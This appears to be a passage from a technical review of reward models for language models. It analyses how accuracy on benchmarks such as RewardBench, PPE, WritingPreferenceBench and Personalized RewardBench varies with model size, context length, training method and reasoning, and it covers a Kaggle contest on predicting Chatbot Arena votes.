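Larger models were not reliably more accurate at long context lengths. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 8-billion one by 26 points at 4,000 tokens but scored lower at 16,000, 32,000 and 128,000. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. Their results are more mixed, because Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters stayed above chance at every length. They didn't test a smaller Qwen2.5 model, so its size may not be the reason.

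They addressed the problem by training on long text. To get reliable labels, they picked out the relevant passages, had a strong model judge answers from those passages alone, and padded the text with irrelevant material up to the target length. Training on these examples raised Con-J's average across the six scores from 30.7% to 58.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 45.5% to 61.0%.

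Avoiding truncation can't explain the whole gain, because Con-J's score doubled at 16,000 tokens, well within the length it already accepted. Better judgment doesn't explain all of it either. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, both trained models scored between 48% and 55%, about what guessing would give, so at those lengths the training seems mainly to have taught them to give a valid answer. Both were clearly better than chance only at the shortest and longest lengths, 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

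A scalar reward model avoids the format problem, since it always outputs a number. Tang and colleagues tested two, both with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1, was right on 71.9% of the 1,000 pairs, averaged over all lengths, without extra training. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters was right on 62.9% of the same pairs. The other scalar model, an older one built on Llama 3, scored 56.2%. Llama 3 accepts only 8,192 tokens, so truncation may have contributed to the 15.7-point gap between the two scalar models, but their training data also differ.

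Long-context training barely raised either scalar model's score on pairs. Skywork's score rose to 72.1% and the older model's to 58.8%, but both increases could be due to chance. The reported improvement in Skywork's overall score, from 50.1% to 52.4%, came almost entirely from the rankings.

### Separating the limit from the judgment

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows how much a length limit alone can distort a score. It used 243 items from Tang and colleagues' benchmark to test small models designed for quick verdicts, and it counted any item too long for a model as wrong. Two models with limits of about 32,000 tokens scored between 45% and 46%, which looks worse than guessing. On the 150 to 160 items that fit within their limits, they scored 73.8% and 70.4%.

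The items the models accepted are shorter and may be easier, so the models wouldn't necessarily do as well on the rest with a higher context limit. Another model, Clef-flash, scored only 43.9% on the items it accepted, so the limit was not its only problem.

In the same test, 216 items fit within the context limit of Kev-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and it got 62.5% of them right. On those items, Anthropic's Haiku scored 8.6 points higher and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 19 points higher. The context limit can't explain these gaps, because the comparison excludes every item that exceeded it. Greater capacity may explain them, but the models also differ in training, and the sizes of the commercial ones are not public. With so few items, the 95% interval for the gap to Haiku is wide, from 0.9 to 16.2 points.

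Reward models that read both answers together lose accuracy when the answers are long. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested reward models on records of AI agents working on tasks with tools. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than chance. It dropped most in the design that puts two full records into one input. The paper suggests that the doubled length caused this, which fits the token budget above, since two records of 20,000 tokens each make an input of 40,000.

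### Long answers

Huang, He and colleagues tested long answers instead of long documents. The preferred answers in their benchmark average about 3,200 tokens, and the longest has over 36,000. GPT-4o and Gemini were used to choose the preferred answers, except in mathematics, where an automatic check was used. Outside mathematics, the model being tested has to score the preferred answer above three others.

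A few pairs of models here share a training recipe and differ in size. In the pair that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, accuracy rose from 71.5% with 8 billion parameters to 74.4% with 70 billion. This gain of 0.9 points per doubling of size is close to the pair's gain of 1.1 on RewardBench 2, where answers are shorter. A second pair, built on Tulu 3, rose from 66.5% to 73.9%, or 2.4 points per doubling, compared with 1.3 on RewardBench 2. In both pairs, size helped at least about as much with long answers as with short ones.

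Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, scored lower than its 3-billion-parameter one, at 71.5% compared with 74.9%. This result is suspect because Huang and colleagues also list the larger model at 74.5% on RewardBench 2, where Liu and colleagues had reported 84.1%. The larger model may not have run correctly.

Huang and colleagues also planted a single factual or safety error at different places in answers of different lengths. The accuracy of generative models depended strongly on the position of the error and the length of the answer. Scalar models handled longer answers well, though the position of the error still mattered, and their accuracy depended less on the length of their training examples than that of generative models did. These findings and Skywork's result on long documents suggest that a scalar reward model trained on fairly short text can often judge longer text,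 as long as it can process the whole text.

### Varying length and size together

No published study appears to vary both input length and parameter count on human labels. Researchers could do this by training scalar reward models from one family, with perhaps 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same Chatbot Arena votes with maximum lengths of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, then testing every model at every limit.

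Testing one trained model on both the truncated and full versions of the same conversations would show how much the missing text affects accuracy, because the weights stay the same. Conversations under 1,024 tokens would serve as a control, since truncation can't affect them. If models trained at longer limits did better on these conversations, the gain would have to come from training. If large models gained more from the full text than small ones did, that would suggest they use long text better, since both would have received the same extra evidence.

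The test would need many long conversations. With 1,000 of them, the gain from longer input at one model size would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between the gains at two sizes would have one of about 2 points. With 10,000, the standard error of that difference would fall below 0.7 points. The researchers would also need a way to tell whether voters had read to the end, such as the time they spent on the page. If voters only skim long answers, the first thousand tokens may be enough for a reward model to predict their votes.

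## Comparisons among independently trained reward models

Most published reward models were trained independently by different groups, using different backbones, data and methods. If a 70-billion-parameter model beats an 8-billion-parameter one by five points on a leaderboard, size may therefore account for all of the gap, part of it or none.

Among independently trained reward models, a small model's high score still shows that a model of that size can reach that score, and a high score from any model shows that the test's accuracy ceiling is at least about that high. A low score from a large model is much weaker evidence about size, because the model's data or training may have caused it.

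### Forty backbones trained on the same data

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) removed some of this variation by training 40 chat models from ten publishers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, on the same small datasets. The researchers trained each model twice, once with the Bradley-Terry loss on the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs and once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings. The regression models predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and a weighted sum of those predictions gives the score. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each model and tested the trained models on RewardBench 1.

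Ahrabian and colleagues then sorted the models into three size groups and compared the best backbone in each group with Meta's Llama 3 models, the usual choice at the time. The best backbone was ahead by 3 to 14%. They call these gains relative, but the figures match the percentage-point differences in their score tables.

The models in the smallest group are only loosely similar in size. Gemma-2-2B, which beat Llama-3.2-1B by 14.3 points, has 2.6 billion parameters to the Llama model's 1.2 billion. The middle group gives a cleaner comparison because Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are almost the same size. With the Bradley-Terry loss, Qwen2.5-3B scored 70.5% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.9%. This 13.6-point gap is slightly larger than the one between the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

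The effect of size itself depended on the training method, as the table shows for four families.

| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | Regression (%) | Bradley-Terry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
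| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 78.9 | 56.8 |
| Phi-3-small | 7.4 | 72.4 | 74.1 |

For Gemma 2, the larger backbone gained 5.5 points per doubling with regression but only 1.3 with the Bradley-Terry loss. For Microsoft's Phi-3, the larger model was 6.5 points worse with one method and 17.3 points better with the other, so someone comparing two finished Phi-3 reward models could have concluded either that size helps or that it hurts.

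Across the ten families with more than one size, regression scores rose with every increase in size, except in Phi-3. The steepest gains were among the smallest models. Qwen2.5 rose from 59.0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 78.6% with 1.5 billion, then more slowly to 80.8% with 3 billion and 86.5% with 7 billion.

None of these scores is close to the limit set by model capacity. The best regression model reached 88.1%, while Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% on the same benchmark after training on 26 million pairs. The study therefore measures how much each backbone learns from a few thousand examples, and the gaps between backbones might shrink with more data.

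Newer backbones did better at the same size. Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter models scored 75.2% (Qwen1.5), 81.0% (Qwen2) and 86.5% (Qwen2.5), and the 1.5-billion version of Qwen2.5 beat the 7-billion version of Qwen1.5. Accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining text across the three 7-billion models, which were pretrained on 4, 7 and 18 trillion tokens, but Gemma-2-9B, pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, outscored Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained on 15 trillion. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted a formula to predict reward model scores from other benchmarks and training figures. The fitted formula included the parameter count and four benchmark scores, but the token count had no weight in it.

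Chat training also affects the score, even when the parameter count and original pretraining are the same. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9% with pretraining alone and 84.2% after the first stage of Tulu 3's chat training, in which the model imitates example answers. Two later stages, meant to improve the chat model further, lowered the score to 80.2%.

### Do wrong labels explain the hardest errors?

Ahrabian and colleagues checked whether some of the pairs that strong models get wrong are mislabeled. They sampled 50 of the RewardBench pairs that their ten best models missed most often. Three senior doctoral students in language technology judged the pairs, and their majority verdict agreed with the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50.

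Every good model will appear to miss a mislabelled pair, so such pairs should be unusually common in this sample. Finding only one in 50 is therefore strong evidence that wrong labels are rare on RewardBench 1. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels runs from almost zero to about 11%.

The best of the 40 backbones missed about 12% of the benchmark. If 2% of those misses came from wrong labels, correcting the labels would raise its score by 0.2 points. If 11% did, the gain would be 1.3 points, so label noise can't explain why the model scores only 88%. Label noise could matter more for models that score around 95%, since 1.3 points would be about a quarter of their errors.

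A majority vote also hides some disagreement. If each student had independently matched the label 92% of the time, the majority would have matched it on about 98% of pairs. RewardBench 1 consists of pairs that people built and verified to have a clear winner, so the check provides no information about noise in single votes from Chatbot Arena.

### A reward model with 400 million parameters

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained a family of models called TinyRM, with only 150 and 400 million parameters. The models are built on ModernBERT, which reads text in both directions and learns by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next word. TinyRM gets an instruction, two answers and an unfinished sentence about which answer is better, and fills in the number of the better answer. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one 400-million-parameter model on all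 three.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 1, in percent, with two outside models for comparison.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists, 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM specialists, 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for all, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
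| Llama3-SteerLM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The larger specialists matched a model 175 times their size on reasoning and came within 4 points of it on safety. The comparison somewhat favours TinyRM because it receives both answers at once, while in the standard RewardBench procedure a model scores each answer separately.

It is also unclear what TinyRM learned about reasoning. The OpenAssistant model has the same number of parameters but scored 38.5%, well below chance, so it must have given higher scores to some feature of the wrong answers. TinyRM, which trained on 54,600 reasoning pairs, may have learned to penalise that feature without checking the mathematics or code. RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, would be a better test of whether 400 million parameters are enough to judge reasoning.

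TinyRM scored 11 points below the 70-billion-parameter model on chat. Pan suspected the cause was that ModernBERT, unlike most large backbones, had no conversational training. After one training pass through a set of conversations, the chat specialist's score rose from 78.8% to 83.9%. This closed almost half of the gap, so some of the gap was due to a lack of suitable training rather than to size.

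Within the TinyRM family, going from 150 to 400 million parameters, or 1.4 doublings, added 5.3 points on chat, 7.9 on reasoning and 10.9 on safety. A single model for all three domains scored 10.8 points below the specialists of the same size. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, larger models learned helpfulness and harmlessness together with less interference, so extra parameters may be most useful when one model has to judge every domain. Pan trained the combined model at only one size, so the TinyRM results don't test this possibility.

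### Creative writing

Chat answers can still differ in accuracy or relevance. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to remove such differences and leave only taste. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, poems, speeches and other texts, all written by language models. The researchers first discarded texts with serious errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity. The benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

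Four scalar reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters averaged 52.7% across the two languages, which Ying and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance. However, one of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, nearly nine standard errors above 50%. Another, AceMath-7B, specializes in mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well.

The researchers also conclude that size made no difference, since a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model did no better than models with 7 or 8 billion. The English half of this evidence is doubtful because the published English scores for the Skywork model and AceMath-7B are identical in seven of eight genres and on average, which looks like a copying error.

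In Chinese, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% and the three smaller ones scored between 52.0% and 55.6%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The larger model had no advantage, but it wasn't clearly worse. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same Skywork project scored 52.0%, so neither size predicted these annotators' preferences much better than chance. Because both models were still near chance after training, the lack of a gain from size is weak evidence about the effect of capacity.

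Ying and colleagues also stress how much scores varied between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre seems to have only 11 pairs, which would give a score a standard error of about 15 points.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored highest, with 81.8% accuracy on the English pairs. The accuracy ceiling is therefore at least about 80%, so annotator disagreement can't explain why the scalar models did so badly. Style might explain part of the high score. The benchmark is supposed to match texts for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so an unusually long text was probably preferred.

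### Preferences of particular people

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on preferences that differ from person to person. Each of its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society comes from a different user and has a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. In the main test, the reward models saw the question and both answers, but not the list or any other information about the user.

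No model reached 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, with 74.8% overall, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. The table gives overall accuracy, in percent, for the model families with several sizes. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

| Family | Type | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | Scalar | 67.3 (1B) | 67.3 (3B) | 68.8 (8B) |
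| InternLM2 | Scalar | 54.9 (1.8B) | 71.4 (7B) | 66.1 (20B) |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5) | Generative | 67.6 (7B) | – | 68.1 (14B) |
| R3 (Qwen3) | Generative | 66.3 (4B) | 68.1 (8B) | 69.9 (14B) |
| mR3 (Qwen3) | Generative | 66.1 (4B) | 66.2 (8B) | 64.1 (14B) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that accuracy on personal preferences is not a direct function of model size. As size increased, accuracy rose steadily in the R3 family, rose sharply and then fell in InternLM2, and changed little in the other three families. Some of the differences may come from how the researchers ran the models. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 68.5% across subject areas in their main results but 62.0% in a later check on the same answers. With the lower figure, it would be the worst of the three Skywork models instead of the best.

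When Gemini-3-Flash also received the user's profile and list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, depending on the subject. The main obstacle was therefore missing information, not noise in the labels. Without information about the user, a reward model can only predict what a typical person would want. Adding parameters does not provide the missing details, such as whether this particular user cares about the cost of a hobby.

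When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the input, accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to the models never having trained on such input. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of points to look for.

Even the scores near 70% may not reflect much knowledge of taste. Human raters found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones. A classifier that only counted function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the preferred answer in 61 to 65% of pairs after training on part of the benchmark. The reward models were not trained on the benchmark, but they could also have picked up on general differences between the two kinds of answer.

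The accuracy ranking also predicted only loosely how well the models chose answers. Ma and colleagues had six scalar models choose the best of 16 answers, and an AI judge with access to the users' lists scored the choices. The smallest InternLM2 model came second despite its accuracy of 54.9%. Across the six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.26.

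### Does written reasoning raise the limit?

A generative reward model that writes out its reasoning uses more computation for each verdict without needing more parameters. Ying and colleagues credit this for the 81.8% accuracy on creative writing and suggest that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

Their other results fit this explanation less well. They tested two more RM-R1 models, with backbones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese, and the 14-billion version scored 62.5% and 62.6%. All three RM-R1 models reason before they answer, but the two with 7 billion parameters were 25 points apart in English.

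Reasoning did not consistently help general-purpose language models either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which Ying and colleagues class as non-reasoning, scored 68.7%. Preference training on a suitable backbone therefore seems to matter more than reasoning.

The larger of the two DeepSeek-based models, at twice the size, scored 5.7 points higher in English and 12.3 points higher in Chinese. Size may not explain all of that difference, because DeepSeek built the smaller backbone from a mathematics model and the larger one from a general model. On Personalized RewardBench, where both RM-R1 models have ordinary Qwen2.5 backbones, the model twice the size scored half a point higher. Both scored about the same as Skywork's scalar models there, so RM-R1's lead on creative writing did not extend to this other subjective test.

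J1, a 2025 family of generative reward models from Meta, covers a wider range of sizes. Meta built both models on Llama backbones and used reinforcement learning to train them to reason before giving a verdict.

| Benchmark | J1, 8 billion (%) | J1, 70 billion (%) | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 60.3 | 66.3 | 1.9 |
| PPE Correctness | 59.2 | 72.9 | 4.4 |

Increasing J1's size improved its accuracy more than twice as much at judging correctness as at predicting human votes. When a question has a right answer, the model can work it out in writing and compare its solution with both candidates, and larger models solve more questions correctly. A model can't work out which answer a Chatbot Arena visitor will prefer in the same way, though larger models still predicted this better.

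Both slopes are steeper than those of the scalar control models in the WorldPM study, which gained 0.4 to 0.6 points per doubling on PPE Preference between 7 and 72 billion parameters. But J1 also started from a lower score. Even with 70 billion parameters, it predicted human votes slightly less accurately than Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter scalar model, which scored 67.6%. Written reasoning may increase the benefit of size, but these scores are not evidence that it raises the limit on predicting human votes. A clean test would be to train a scalar and a generative model from the same backbone on the same pairs, at several sizes.

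Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, use written text in a different way. Their method, FLIP, shows a language model only the answer and asks it to infer the prompt. The reward is the overlap between the words of the inferred prompt and those of the real one, measured by the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the real prompt + words in the inferred prompt)

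Suppose the prompt is "List three ways to save water at home". The model might infer the prompt "Give tips to save water at home" from a good answer. This shares five words with the original prompt, so the answer gets a reward of 2 × 5 / (8 + 7) = 0.67. The model might infer "Explain how household water bills work" from an answer about water bills. This shares one word with the original, so the reward is 0.14. The model does not have to compare the quality of the answers, and it needs no preference training.

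Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four domains of RewardBench 2, where chance accuracy is 25%. The models averaged 34.5% with the FLIP method. When they judged the answers directly, the best of three formats averaged 21.0%, which is below chance, perhaps because small models often gave tied or unusable verdicts.

Almost all of FLIP's advantage over guessing comes from Focus, the domain that tests whether an answer stays on topic. FLIP averaged 59.6% there, compared with 27.9% on factual errors, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on precise instructions. One would expect this from the method, since an answer with an arithmetic error usually still reveals what the question was.

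Size also appears to matter less with FLIP. When Qwen3 models rated each answer directly, their average rose from 16.2% with 0.6 billion parameters to 32.2% with 8 billion, or 4.3 points per doubling. With FLIP, the same models went from 36.3% to 39.7%, or 0.9 points per doubling. The larger gain with direct ratings therefore partly reflects small models' difficulty with rating, not only what they can recognise in an answer.

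Preference training yields much higher accuracy than either direct prompting or FLIP. On Focus, Qwen3-4B scored 51.3% with the best direct format and 66.8% with FLIP, while Skywork's reward model with a Qwen3 backbone of the same size scored 96.6%. A small language model that judges badly when prompted can therefore still become a good reward model with training.

### Predicting Chatbot Arena votes in a contest

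In 2024, LMSYS and the contest site Kaggle ran a contest in predicting Chatbot Arena votes, with $100,000 in prizes. The organisers provided about 55,000 votes for training and kept another 25,000 hidden for testing. For each pair of answers, entries had to give the probability that each answer would win and the probability of a tie. The score was the log loss, which, like the Bradley-Terry loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

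Lower log loss is better, and giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores ln 3, or 1.10. *Kaggle August 2024* (2024), a contestant's blog, describes two trial entries that show how severely log loss penalizes overconfidence. One put all its confidence in a random outcome for each pair, and the other used random probabilities. The first scored 23.8 and the second 1.35, both worse than equal probabilities.

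Noisy votes limit how low the log loss can go, just as they limit accuracy. If voters split 60% to 25% to 15% on every pair, even a perfect predictor would have a log loss of 0.94, not far below the 1.10 from giving all three outcomes equal probability. Li, whose entry came fourth, allowed for such noise even in the easiest cases. After looking at the training votes, Li assigned fixed probabilities to pairs with one empty answer: 88% for the other answer, 8% for a tie and 4% for the empty one. For two identical answers, Li gave a tie a probability of only 88%. Some visitors evidently voted by accident or without paying much attention.

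Contestants also found that the backbone mattered. Li reports that Gemma-2-9B did much better than 8-billion-parameter Llama models. But in Skywork's experiments, the same Gemma model and Llama-3.1-8B scored within half a point of each other on Arena votes, so the better choice may depend on the training data.

The winning entry also ran on Gemma-2-9B. According to Golubev, the winner first trained models such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B on the votes, in five runs that each held out a different fifth of the data. For each run, the winner then trained a copy of Gemma-2-9B to reproduce the large model's probabilities, a technique called distillation. Finally, the winner averaged the trained weights of the five copies into a single model.

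A small model distilled from a large one gets more information from each pair than one trained directly on the votes. A vote shows only that answer A won. The large model might give A a 55% chance, B 30% and a tie 15%, so the small model can also learn that the pair was close. The large model's probabilities also average over what it learned from many similar pairs, so one careless vote has less influence.

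The win suggests that a model with 9 billion parameters can predict votes better than contestants' models of that size usually did when trained on the votes alone. If so, large reward models usually do better partly because they learn better from noisy labels, and distillation can pass some of that advantage to a smaller model. But Golubev gives no scores for the large models, the distilled model or an otherwise identical Gemma model trained without distillation. Averaging five copies may also have contributed to the win.

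The contest also leaves open whether larger models would have predicted preferences more accurately, because contestants had to run their entries on Kaggle's modest hardware, which favoured small models. Golubev considers it remarkable that one contestant ran a 33-billion-parameter model on two T4 graphics cards.

An experiment with two teachers could show where the benefit of distillation comes from. Both teachers would be trained on the same votes, but one would have 70 billion parameters and the other 9 billion. Two identical 9-billion-parameter students would then each learn from the probabilities of a different teacher. If the students improved equally, the benefit would come from smoother labels. If the larger teacher's student improved more, that teacher must have learned patterns in the votes that a small model can represent but doesn't learn from the votes alone.
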